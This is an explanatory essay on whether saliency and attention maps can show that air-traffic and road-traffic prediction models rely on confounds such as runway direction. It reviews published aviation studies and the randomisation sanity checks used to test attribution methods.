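# Testing whether saliency maps reveal a vision model's reliance on runway direction and other confounds

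## Runway direction as a confound, and what a saliency map shows

Some machine-learning models in air transport take an image of the traffic as input and predict delay, taxi time or the complexity of the scene. The image is a grid of pixels showing vehicle positions, sometimes with extra channels for speed, heading or earlier moments. The model's builders want its predictions to depend on operational patterns, meaning features of the traffic itself, such as the length of a queue, the spacing between aircraft or two converging flows. One way to check is to draw a saliency map, which scores each part of the input by its importance to the model's output, and ask an expert whether the high scores fall in reasonable places.

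Runway direction, the way an airport uses its runways for landing and take-off, complicates this check. A change of direction rearranges almost the whole image. Direction depends on the wind, so it also tends to coincide with particular weather and therefore with particular levels of delay. A model can therefore score well by recognising the direction while making little use of the queues. A variable like this, associated with both the image and the outcome, is called a confound. Its visible effect on the image is a spurious cue, and a decision rule a model learns from that cue is a shortcut.

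### How wind sets the direction

Lift depends on an aircraft's speed through the air, but the length of the runway limits its speed over the ground. NASA illustrates the difference with two aircraft that each need 120 mph of airspeed to take off, one facing a 20 mph wind and the other with the same wind behind it. The aircraft facing the wind reaches 120 mph of airspeed at 100 mph over the ground and lifts off. At that ground speed the other has only 80 mph of airspeed, and it must accelerate to 140 mph over the ground. At equal, constant acceleration, distance grows with the square of ground speed, so the tailwind take-off uses about twice as much runway. Wind also changes ground speed on landing. In an example from *Training and Safety Tip*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, an aircraft approaching at 60 knots of airspeed into a 10-knot wind has a ground speed of 50 knots,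 or 70 if it approaches from the opposite end.

In the United States, the supervisor or controller in charge of the tower chooses the runway. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Section 5. Runway Selection*, they are to assign the runway most nearly aligned with the wind when it blows at 5 knots or more, and a designated "calm wind" runway below that. They may use another runway if it is operationally advantageous or a runway use programme is in effect, but tailwind and crosswind take precedence over delay, capacity and noise. A separate FAA order lists further reasons for not using the runway best aligned with the wind, including runway length and the available approach aids. Wind therefore largely, but not completely, determines runway direction, and the link is weak in light wind.

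NASA's runway configuration assistant, an experimental aid for controllers, offers some evidence of how strong the link is in practice. A runway configuration is the set of active runways and their directions of use. The assistant was trained on controllers' past decisions and recommends a configuration for each hour from 32 numbers, which encode the hour of the day, arrival and departure traffic, two wind components, cloud ceiling, visibility and the category of flying weather. In 2025 Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues, in *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model*, measured which inputs drive its recommendations at Charlotte, Dallas/Fort Worth and Denver. They used SHAP, a method from game theory that averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs, and permutation, which shuffles one input across the data and measures how much accuracy falls.

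At Charlotte and Dallas/Fort Worth, both methods ranked wind first, and SHAP ranked cloud ceiling and visibility next. At Denver they disagreed. SHAP still ranked wind first, but permutation ranked the hour of the day first. Part of that disagreement may arise because the study averages the SHAP scores within each group of inputs instead of adding them, which shrinks the score for a block of six hourly columns more than the score for the two wind columns. The Denver model was also much weaker, matching the controllers' choice 52.97% of the time, against 81.78% at Charlotte and 80.22% at Dallas/Fort Worth. In *Towards Fair and Explainable AI in Aviation*, Razzaghi, Chour and colleagues name traffic volume, along with surface wind, as a primary driver of the choice, yet shuffling arrivals and departures barely changed the assistant's accuracy at Charlotte or Dallas/Fort Worth.

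For those two airports, the conclusion that wind matters most seems to hold, at least as a description of the model. But if runway direction at Denver depends on the time of day, it also varies with daily changes in demand, and would therefore be associated with congestion even in perfect weather.

### What a change of direction does to the image

At an airport with a single runway running from west to east, when aircraft take off and land towards the west, departures queue at the eastern end. Arrivals come in over the same end, roll out westward and taxi back to the terminal. When the wind reverses, departures queue at the western end, arrivals approach from the other side of the airfield, and the taxi flows reverse. In a heading channel, most of the values along the runway change by 180 degrees. Because the runway direction affects almost all of the image, a model can recover it very easily,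 far more easily than it can distinguish a queue of five from a queue of eight.

Changing the runway direction disrupts traffic. Casper's *Air Traffic 101*, an explainer on a software vendor's site, describes how controllers reroute and resequence airborne traffic for the new flow, which can cause airborne holds and delays. Ebensperger and colleagues explain that the designers of NASA's assistant built in a penalty for rapid configuration changes because controllers prefer a stable configuration. A direction therefore tends to persist, and long runs of consecutive snapshots share it.

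Four causal paths connect these things:

- Wind sets the runway direction, and the direction shapes the image.
- Weather causes delay by routes that have nothing to do with direction, for example when low visibility obliges controllers to space aircraft further apart.
- Direction can change the airport's capacity, and capacity affects delay.
- A long queue appears in the image and also means a long wait.

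Builders of a queue-reading model have only the last of these paths in mind. The first two together are enough to link image and delay without involving the queue. A passing front turns the wind and lowers the cloud, which both changes the image and raises delay. *A Predictive Services Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations* (Romani de Oliveira, Ayhan and colleagues, 2025) offers support for the third path. The team, largely from Boeing, states that weather affects runway configuration, which then affects airport capacity, and trains a predictor of configuration before its predictor of capacity. Their design assumes this causal order. Their test on Frankfurt traffic measures how well the system predicts arrivals and departures, and the results would have been much the same if configuration only varied with the weather and did not itself affect capacity.

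### Marker, cause or viewing condition

Whether a model ought to rely on runway direction depends on the role that direction plays at the airport in question.

Runway direction can be a marker of weather or season. Suppose an airport uses one direction mostly in winter, when de-icing and low cloud slow traffic, and the other mostly in summer. Direction then predicts delay, even though reversing it would not change the delay. A model that relies on direction will predict well until the association breaks, for example in a winter with unusual winds.

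Runway direction can be a real cause of delay. One direction may put the departure end far from the terminal, so every aircraft taxis further, or may leave fewer runways available for arrivals. Delay is then higher in that direction whatever the season, and a forecaster who left direction out would lose useful information.

Runway direction can also change what a line of aircraft means. At the single-runway airport, six aircraft in a line near the eastern end are a departure queue when traffic flows west, but are more likely to be arrivals that have just left the runway when traffic flows east. A model has to use direction to interpret the line correctly, so evidence that its output depends on direction does not by itself show a fault.

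The roles can coexist at one airport, and nothing in the image determines which one applies. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a correlation as spurious when it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to the task as intended. Its running example is a classifier that sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The lake behind a bird is a spurious feature if the task is to judge the bird by its own characteristics, but if the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the lake would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

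Whether a traffic model's reliance on runway direction is an error depends on how its output is used. If an airline wants only a forecast of this afternoon's delay, the model can rely on direction as a cause of delay without error, and even relying on it as a marker may be tolerable if somebody monitors the marker. A controller, however, takes the output as a measure of the queue and might hold aircraft at the gate because of it. For that use, relying on direction as a marker is an error, and so is relying on it as a cause where it stands in for the queue, because a gate hold shortens queues but doesn't change the direction. In either setting, an explanation is wrong if it credits the queue with a prediction that came from the direction.

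Runway direction can carry real information about traffic, as it does at Incheon airport in South Korea. Runways are numbered by compass heading in tens of degrees, so runways 15 and 33 are the same strip used in opposite directions, south-east and north-west. In *Multi-Agent Inverted Transformer for Flight Trajectory Prediction*, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained a model on arrivals within 70 nautical miles of the airport and compared its predictions in one scene for each direction. Traffic near the airport is more complex and irregular in the runway 15 scene. They attribute this to the largely unavailable airspace to the north, near the North Korean border, which forces arrivals for runway 15 to merge earlier.

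Two illustrative scenes are weak evidence for a general difference, and the paper does not count merges or conflicts by direction. The mechanism is still plausible, and it does not depend on the weather. A complexity model might well be right to give runway 15 traffic a higher average score. But if it gave every runway 15 scene the same high score, whether the scene had three aircraft or fifteen, it would have learned to use runway direction as a shortcut for complexity.

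### An invented airport

This example uses an invented airport with a single west–east runway and a record of 1,000 hours, half of them in each direction.

| Invented airport | Congested hours | Uncongested hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flows west | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Traffic flows east | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The rule "congested if traffic flows west, otherwise not" is right in 400 of the westward hours and 400 of the eastward hours, or 80% of the 1,000 hours. Half of all hours are congested, so a constant guess would be right 50% of the time. The rule does not use the number of aircraft on the airfield, and it misses every congested hour when traffic flows east.

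A model that counted the queue and made some mistakes could also reach 80%, so that figure doesn't show whether a model is counting the queue or relying on runway direction. The counts also don't show why the westward hours are worse, because the table would be identical whether westward flow came with winter storms or a long taxi route.

There are reasons to expect the model to learn the direction rule. *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that a standard training procedure supplies images and labels and rewards low average error, without specifying how to solve the task. The survey also reports that models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. At the invented airport, the direction is easy to see in nearly every snapshot, while the queue occupies a few pixels and its length changes from minute to minute.

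### Four ways to draw the map

An attribution method computes the scores in a saliency map. Four are common in work on vision models: input gradients, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the three that use gradients. Below, $x$ is the traffic image, $x_i$ is the value of one pixel, and $f(x)$ is the model's output, such as the predicted delay.

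Input gradients score a pixel by the slope of the output with respect to it:

$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

If the image has several channels, the score is usually the largest absolute value among them. It measures how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in the pixel. Wang and colleagues note that the main weakness is saturation, where the slope can be close to zero for a feature on which the model depends heavily, just as one more aircraft makes no difference to a prediction that is already at its maximum. In traffic images, a pixel that marks an aircraft is also either occupied or empty, so an infinitesimal change to it doesn't correspond to any real traffic.

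Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which pass the image through layers of small filters. The last such layer produces a set of coarse grids $A_1, \dots, A_K$, each recording where in the image one learned feature is present. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average slope of the output with respect to it, adds the grids up and discards negative values:

$$\text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k} \omega_k A_k\Big), \qquad \omega_k = \text{average over positions of } \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A_k}$$

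ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so regions that lower the prediction don't appear on the map. Software then stretches the coarse grid over the full image. One bright patch can easily cover a runway end, the queue beside it and the last stretch of the approach.

Integrated gradients compare the image with a baseline $b$ that stands for the absence of information. The method moves from baseline to image in a straight line and accumulates the slopes on the way:

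$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In practice, a sum over a few dozen to a few hundred steps approximates the integral. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness, and the method is less affected by saturation because the path starts far from the image. The scores depend a good deal on the baseline. With an all-zero baseline, which for a traffic image means an empty airfield, the factor $(x_i - b_i)$ is zero wherever the image is empty. Every empty pixel at the eastern runway end therefore gets a score of exactly zero, even though an empty eastern end reveals the direction as plainly as a crowded western one.

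Occlusion needs no gradients. The analyst covers a patch $P$ of the image with a neutral value, runs the model again and records the difference:

$$a_P = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } P \text{ covered})$$

The analyst then moves the patch and repeats until the patches have covered the whole image. A large difference indicates that the output depends on what the patch covered. Wang and colleagues argue that removing any part of an input also adds noise, which makes it hard to separate the effect of losing an important feature from the effect of the removal itself. Covering three aircraft in the middle of a queue leaves a gap that controllers would seldom allow, and the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary queues.

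The four methods measure different quantities, so two maps of the same model can disagree even when both are computed correctly. More fundamentally, Wang and colleagues point out that an image with $d$ pixels has $d$ unknown scores and only one output to constrain them, so infinitely many solutions are possible. Researchers narrow the choice with axioms such as completeness, but Wang and colleagues warn that these may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful.

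### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the model relies on the cue is a fact about the model and does not depend on any saliency map. At the invented airport, the model relies on runway direction if its prediction changes when the direction changes and the number of waiting aircraft stays the same.

A saliency map is faithful if it correctly shows what the model's output depends on, whether or not the map looks sensible to an expert. It can fail by leaving out a cue the model uses, or by raising a false alarm, which means pointing to a spurious cue the model does not rely on. An expert's approval is not evidence of faithfulness, because a map that highlights the queue looks just as good to the expert when the model does not use the queue.

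A viewer who does not suspect the cue can miss it even when the saliency map is faithful. Suppose the invented airport's model follows the direction rule and recognises westward flow by the presence of aircraft at the eastern end. A faithful map is bright over that end, where the departure queue stands, so a controller who expects the model to rely on the queue will take the map as confirmation.

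*Navigating Shortcuts* describes a family of detection methods in which a domain expert inspects the explanations and decides which features are spurious. In one case, radiologists examined saliency maps of a model for lung images and looked for high scores on laterality markers, arrows and image borders. These are separate objects unrelated to the disease, and a radiologist can identify them on sight. Runway direction appears in a traffic image as the arrangement of the same aircraft that make up the queue, not as a separate object.

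## How published transport models have been explained

A model for LaGuardia airport in New York resembles the invented example. Vargo, Tien and Jafari (2021), in *Airport Taxi Time Prediction and Alerting*, built it to warn traffic managers of long taxi-out times, the times aircraft take to get from the gate to take-off. Some earlier predictors used general features such as queue length and runway configuration, which transfer easily between airports but miss operational detail. Others followed each aircraft through the stages of taxiing, which required a lot of airport-specific work. Vargo and colleagues instead gave a convolutional network the positions of the aircraft and left it to infer the runway configuration "implicitly and automatically". They therefore intended the network to depend on runway direction to some extent.

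### LaGuardia's radar images

The data arrive as a stream of position reports, which the team turned into a stack of images:

1. They laid a grid of 20 by 33 cells over the airfield, fine enough to put aircraft at distinct locations in distinct cells.
2. For each minute, they wrote a 1 in every cell that held an arriving aircraft and a 0 elsewhere, and did the same for departures in a separate channel.
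3. They added each aircraft's ground speed and its taxi time so far, again with separate channels for arrivals and departures, which makes six channels.
4. They stacked the grids for the latest 30 minutes.

The result is a block of 118,800 numbers, nearly all of them zero. The network slides small filters over it in latitude, longitude and time. The input has no heading channel, but a cluster of departures at one end of a runway reveals the runway direction in a single grid, and successive grids show which way the aircraft are moving.

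A second branch of the network processes eight summary statistics for the same 30 minutes, including the average taxi-out time of aircraft now on the ground and the number of departures expected in the next two hours. The network combines both branches and outputs the probability that the average taxi-out time will exceed a set threshold within the next hour.

The team trained one model for each of four airports: LaGuardia, Kennedy, Newark and Philadelphia. Each model had between 130,000 and 170,000 samples from 2015 to 2019. The team used the first 60% for training, the next 20% to decide when to stop training, and the last 20% for testing. At LaGuardia, the model was correct in about 80% of the cases that warranted an alert and about 80% of those that did not.

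The direction rule at the invented airport happens to have the same two rates, so the rates alone do not show whether the network uses the queue. Separate rates for each runway direction would be more informative, but the paper gives only one pair per airport. The network also receives no weather data, so runway direction may be one of its better indicators of the weather.

### Three heatmaps at LaGuardia

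Vargo and colleagues' paper includes Grad-CAM saliency maps for three moments at LaGuardia. In the first, departures have built up near Runway 13, and the heatmap is bright there. In the second, departures are spread more evenly over the taxiways, and the bright area stretches along the taxiway. In the third, departures use Runway 31 because of the wind, and the bright area is near that runway, which is the same strip as Runway 13 used in the opposite direction. The team concluded, without testing it, that the network tracks departing aircraft and is "not biased on one specific region or unintended input".

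If the maps are faithful, they are evidence against one kind of error, because a network that always relied on the same corner of the airfield would not produce a bright patch that moves with the departures. The claim about unintended input is harder to support. As at the invented airport, a network that had learned only that one direction brings long taxi times could recognise that direction by where departures gather. A faithful map could then be bright near Runway 13 in the first frame and near Runway 31 in the third, as the published maps are. The second frame fits this explanation less well, although aircraft moving along a taxiway also reveal the direction.

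Grad-CAM maps are coarse, which makes the two accounts even harder to separate. *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (2021) applies the method to road video and enlarges the maps by bilinear interpolation, which also blends neighbouring values. The LaGuardia paper does not give the size of its maps before they were enlarged. If the network shrank the grid fourfold in each direction, the map would have only about 5 by 8 cells for the whole airfield.

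The heatmaps also leave out parts of the system. They cover only the airfield, so they assign no score to the eight summary statistics, including the current average taxi-out time, an obvious predictor of the next hour's. To produce the final alerts, the team fed the output of one of the network's intermediate layers to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The maps cannot describe this stage because Grad-CAM needs gradients, and a decision tree's output changes in steps.

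### Traffic images without a saliency map

In *Aircraft Landing Time Prediction with Deep Learning on Trajectory Images*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) predicted how long an aircraft arriving at Singapore Changi takes to land once it comes within 50 nautical miles of the airport. They drew the recent tracks of all arrivals, with the target aircraft in red and the others in blue, and passed the image to a convolutional network. Runway direction is a legitimate input for this task, because an aircraft from the north has further to fly if it must land northwards. The team supplied much of the relevant information separately from the image, as counts of recent arrivals on each runway, a flag for a recent change of landing direction, and wind direction and speed.

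The network can take the direction from these numbers, from the image, or from both, because nothing in the training makes it rely on the numbers alone. A saliency map of the image would miss any dependence that runs through the numbers, so it could show no sign of runway direction even if the prediction depended heavily on it. Huang and colleagues offer no saliency map or other explanation. The only component they removed to see its effect was a module that estimates whether an aircraft will have to hold (circle while it waits to land).

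Their accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Adding the holding module cut the average error from 82.23 seconds to 43.96, but only for one of ten combinations of time windows. For the other nine, the full model's error was about 82 to 94 seconds. The team also split its 8,396 flights, all from November 2022, at random between training and testing. The training data may therefore include flights from around the same time as a test flight, with much the same traffic in view and the same runway direction, and a network can improve its test accuracy by recognising that shared situation.

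A preprint on Guangzhou airport, *Visualizing Numerical Features* (2023), has no saliency map either, but it does compare fine and coarse input grids. Its network classifies each hour's delays as ordinary or severe from a grid with channels for traffic volume, altitude, speed and stormy weather. With 125 by 125 cells, each 2 km wide, the network identified 78% of the severe hours and 83% of the ordinary ones. With 5 by 5 cells, each 50 km wide, it still identified 74% and 75%.

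Cells 50 km wide are too coarse to show queues or the gaps between aircraft, but they preserve the total volume of traffic, the rough position of storms and perhaps the main direction of flow. Much of the network's success therefore seems not to require fine detail. The comparison does not show which of the remaining cues was responsible, and the preprint presents it only as evidence that higher resolution helps.

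A feature's name can also suggest an explanation that nobody has established. *Predicting Flight Delay with Spatio-Temporal Trajectory Convolutional Network and Airport Situational Awareness* (2021) describes a network that compresses aircraft positions on the tarmac into a few numbers, labelled "air traffic complexity" features. A network trained to predict delay will learn whatever numbers help with that, and some of them might encode runway direction.

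### A bright corner of the road network

A longer test of Grad-CAM used road traffic in Shenzhen, in southern China. In a 2022 study, researchers in Shanghai drew Shenzhen's roads in each ten-minute interval of a year as an 82 by 82 image, in which each cell's value reflects how slow its roads are. They trained a convolutional network to assign each image one of five performance levels, from O (best) to IV (worst).

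The Grad-CAM maps were usually bright across the whole city for level II, varied for level III, and were nearly always bright in the south-east for level IV. The researchers inferred that the closely interwoven slow roads there particularly harm the performance of the whole network, and suggested that managers could use such maps to set priorities. They also proposed that a shrinking bright area is a warning sign of worsening traffic. They illustrated this with a few sequences of maps but did not test how well it forecasts traffic.

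The researchers did not alter the traffic in the south-east to see whether the predicted level changed. There is also another possible explanation for the bright corner. The researchers derived the correct level for each interval from all 1,172 road links, so if the south-east tends to be congested whenever the whole city is, the network can do well by relying mainly on that corner, even if the corner contributes no more to the city's congestion than other areas do.

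The researchers came close to this explanation when they studied the network's mistakes and concluded that it had given too much weight to the south-east and too little to the north-west. So they treated the same bright region as an insight into traffic when the prediction was right and as a defect of the model when it was wrong, although the maps alone cannot show which interpretation is correct.

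### Gradients summed over weather images

Lancia, Falanga and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Weather Uncertainty in Air Traffic Prediction Through an Inverse Approach*, used gradients to explain predictions of an aircraft's position up to an hour ahead in the upper airspace managed by controllers at Maastricht. Their model takes six numbers about the flight and three weather images, one of storms and two of wind components. They computed the slope of each prediction with respect to every input, summed the absolute slopes over each image's pixels, and rescaled the nine scores to total 1. If all the inputs mattered equally, each would score about 0.11.

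In the 60-minute model, the storm image and the north–south wind image scored up to 0.16, and the aircraft's current coordinates scored up to 0.18. Ground speed, heading and vertical rate each scored below 0.01. Lancia and colleagues concluded that position and weather are critical and that the maps increase trust in the predictions.

Summing the pixels removes the spatial information from the map. A high score for the storm image might mean that the prediction depends on a storm in the aircraft's path, or that the network recognises the general weather at that time, which all flights in the area share. The sum also grows with the number of pixels. An image of 10,000 pixels with a slope of 0.001 each would have a total of 10, ten times the score of a heading input with a slope of 1, even if the small slopes were mostly noise.

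The team did not check the ranking, for example by retraining the model without one of the inputs. A check would have been useful because an airliner covers several hundred miles in an hour, so its heading should matter a great deal. Either the network predicts position largely from something other than the aircraft's motion, or the slopes understate the importance of heading. The team does not discuss this puzzle, but notes that current latitude scores highly for predicting future latitude and suggests that the model might be following the dynamics of the flight.

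*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) also uses gradients, to explain a software agent that steers an aircraft to a target around a no-fly zone. Bar charts show the relative importance of the aircraft's position, its heading, its distance to the target and the zone's coordinates. When the aircraft is near the zone, the zone's coordinates dominate. The paper presents such charts as insight into how the agent balances safety and efficiency. The result is plausible, but any agent that avoids the zone must respond to its position somehow. One advantage of the chart over a saliency map of a traffic image is that each quantity is a separate input with its own bar.

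### Attention scores as explanations

Other models take a list of aircraft instead of an image and relate the aircraft to one another by a mechanism called attention. For aircraft $i$, the model computes a vector $q_i$, compares it with a vector $k_j$ for every aircraft $j$, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

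Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. The model then updates its description of aircraft $i$ with an average of further vectors $v_j$, weighted by $w_{ij}$. A weight can be large while its effect on the output is small, if $v_j$ is close to zero or if later layers make little use of the result, so $w_{ij}$ is not a reliable measure of aircraft $j$'s influence on aircraft $i$.

*Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (Chai, Yoon and Lee, 2025) applies this interpretation to the kind of trajectory model that Yoon and Lee developed for Incheon. It follows five minutes of arrivals to runway 15L on 14 March 2023 from the standpoint of one aircraft, AC3. At first the model gave high weight to AC2, the aircraft ahead on the same arrival route, and little to AC8, which was coming from the west. Then a controller gave AC8 a shortcut that put it ahead of AC3 in the landing order, and AC8's weight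 rose sharply. At the end, AC4 turned away from the flow and had the lowest weight.

The weights changed when a controller would expect them to, which is more persuasive than one static picture. But AC8 had also just turned towards the same flow as AC3, so the weight might follow the similarity of the two tracks, regardless of how much AC8 affected the predicted path of AC3. Chai and colleagues conclude that their method "effectively deciphers" air traffic situations, but also write that the interpretability of the scores remains an open question. Their example covers only one runway direction, so it does not show how the weights behave in the other.

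Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Time Series to State*, made a stronger claim, that the patterns learned by their model, AeroSense, are physically interpretable. AeroSense represents each aircraft near an airport by 18 numbers and predicts how many aircraft will soon be in the low-altitude approach area and in the busier, higher region. For one traffic situation, the team mapped a score for each aircraft under both predictions. One marked aircraft scored highly for the higher region but not for the approach area, which it was not heading towards. Another, outside both areas, scored low for both.

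The paper gives no formula for the scores on the map, and it is unclear what they measure. AeroSense computes attention once and uses the result for both predictions, so the attention weights are identical, but the scores differ.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the model and some of its inputs, one at a time, and measured the error again. The percentages below are calculated from the average errors they report.

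| Removed from AeroSense | Rise in error, approach area | Rise in error, higher region |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Position | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Speed and heading | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Cockpit speed and altitude settings | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Relation to area boundaries | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Time of day | 9.8% | 13.4% |

These tests examine the model's components and inputs rather than the scores on the map. They also weaken the case for attention as an explanation, since the model predicts almost as well without attention. The team concludes that AeroSense relies mainly on relations between aircraft and airspace, such as whether an aircraft is converging on an area. Yet removing the time of day did more harm than removing those relations in both areas. Time of day can stand in for the daily flight schedule, much as runway direction can stand in for the weather. A map that compares aircraft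 with one another is unlikely to reveal reliance on time of day, because every aircraft in a given situation has the same time values.

### Why a sensible map is weak evidence

The LaGuardia, Shenzhen, Maastricht, Incheon and AeroSense studies draw conclusions from maps or scores without formally checking them. None compares its maps with those of a randomised network, plants a cue whose influence is known, or changes the traffic to see whether the output responds as the map implies. This group is too small to show that no one in transport research has run such a check, but it does show that papers as recent as 2026 still rely on whether an explanation makes operational sense.

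Judging a saliency map by whether it looks sensible can fail badly. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels, so it could do no better than guess. For an image of a zero, most attribution methods still produced maps that looked very similar to those from a properly trained network. A viewer who saw the digit's outline in the map would have found it sensible in both cases.

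Even with a faithful map, plausibility helps only if the map would look less sensible were the model using the wrong cue. Let $Q$ be the hypothesis that the model relies on the operational pattern, $D$ the hypothesis that it relies on a spurious cue, and $M$ the observation that an expert finds the map sensible. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(Q \mid M)}{P(D \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid Q)}{P(M \mid D)} \times \frac{P(Q)}{P(D)}$$

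The first fraction on the right measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose a lung image has a laterality marker in the corner, and $Q$ and $D$ are the only possibilities and equally likely at the start. If a radiologist would approve the map 90% of the time when the model relies on the lung, but only 10% of the time when it relies on the marker, approval raises the probability of $Q$ from 50% to 90%.

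On a final approach path, the straight last stretch before the runway, the same pixels contain both the gaps between aircraft, which the model should use, and the line of aircraft, whose presence on that side of the airfield reveals the runway direction. Suppose the probability that a controller approves a map that is bright along the path is 90% under $Q$ and 85% under $D$. Approval then raises the probability of $Q$ only from 50% to about 51%.

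Consulting more controllers does not solve the problem, because they would all approve the same map for the same reason. As a next step, Chai and colleagues propose adding factors such as weather to their model and comparing its attention scores with the attention patterns of human controllers. The comparison would measure agreement with experts more carefully, but it has the same limit, because a model could match the controllers' attention closely and still base its predictions on something else.

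## Randomisation tests of whether a map depends on the trained model

If a saliency map stays the same when random numbers replace everything a network has learned, the map cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut was learned too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea. One randomises the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the other randomises the training labels. The experiment with randomly labelled digits described above is an example of the label test.

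### Randomising the weights and the labels

The weight test needs a trained network, an image and an attribution method:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the trained weights with random values, like those a network has before training.
3. Compute the map again for the same image.
4. Measure how similar the two maps are.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights in different ways. Replacing all the weights at once gives a single comparison with an untrained network. In the cascading version, they randomised the layers cumulatively from the output down to the input and compared the maps at every stage. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to see which layers the map depended on.

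The label test compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels, where each training image kept its pixels but received another image's label. The second network was trained until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. Because nothing in an image predicts a shuffled label, the network could reach that figure only by memorising, and it did no better than chance on new images. In a traffic version, each snapshot would carry the delay from some other time. If a map stayed the same after this shuffling, it could not be explaining how traffic relates to delay.

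The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, a deep convolutional network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The team randomised its weights in 17 stages. They also ran the weight test on smaller networks trained on two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and used these smaller networks for the label test.

### Measuring the change

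Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels by score in each map and correlates the two sets of ranks. Adebayo and colleagues computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. If the same pixels stay prominent but their signs change at random, the absolute-value correlation stays high while the signed correlation falls to about zero.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches at the same position in two maps, $A$ and $B$, and averages the results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, give the patch score as

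$$\frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{k_2 + 2\,c_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ is a patch's mean, $v$ its variance, $c_{AB}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ small constants. Identical patches score 1. The remaining measure summarises the directions of the edges in each part of a map as a histogram of gradients, and correlates the histograms of the two maps.

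Adebayo and colleagues measured how unrelated maps score by comparing maps for 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise. The average scores were all within 0.005 of zero, so a similarity well above zero on photographs means that the maps have something in common, though on traffic images they can share little more than the empty background.

### Which methods passed in 2018

Several methods in the study are variations on input gradients. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network's ReLU units. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

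| Method | Weights randomised | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients, SmoothGrad | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, outline of the object stays |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |
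| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Reported as a failure |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that input gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, and that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. In a medical example, they computed guided backpropagation maps for a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and for the same network with random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist who approved one would have approved the other.

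Whether integrated gradients and gradient × input passed depended on the measure. Their signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began, but their absolute correlation and structural similarity stayed higher, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages. Grad-CAM passed, but on structural similarity with Inception v3, its maps clustered with those of the two failing methods at the high-similarity end, so an analyst who used only that measure might have failed it.

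The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) addresses the failures by altering the methods. It uses the gradients of every label's score, instead of only the chosen label's, and lets the labels compete for each pixel. With this change, gradient × input passed, and so did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the layers. A model that outputs only an expected delay has no competing labels, so the technique would have to be adapted.

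### Whether the images caused the failures

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that guided backpropagation might have failed because of the images. A correct map for a trained network should highlight a handwritten digit, but a correct map for an untrained network might reasonably do so too, because the digit is the only object in the picture. The task confounds the comparison because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the test uses.

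They therefore designed tasks for which a trained and an untrained network should respond to different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and an untrained one, even on intact digits. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image and trained two networks on the same images, one to identify what had been added and one to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In a third, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made only one of the two relevant to the label. After training, the maps concentrated on the relevant photograph.

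Guided backpropagation and plain gradients thus both passed the redesigned test. The evidence is example maps for two attribution methods, without similarity scores. The test is also easy to pass, because the maps need to differ on only one task. Yona and Greenfeld accept that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones when it is carried out carefully.

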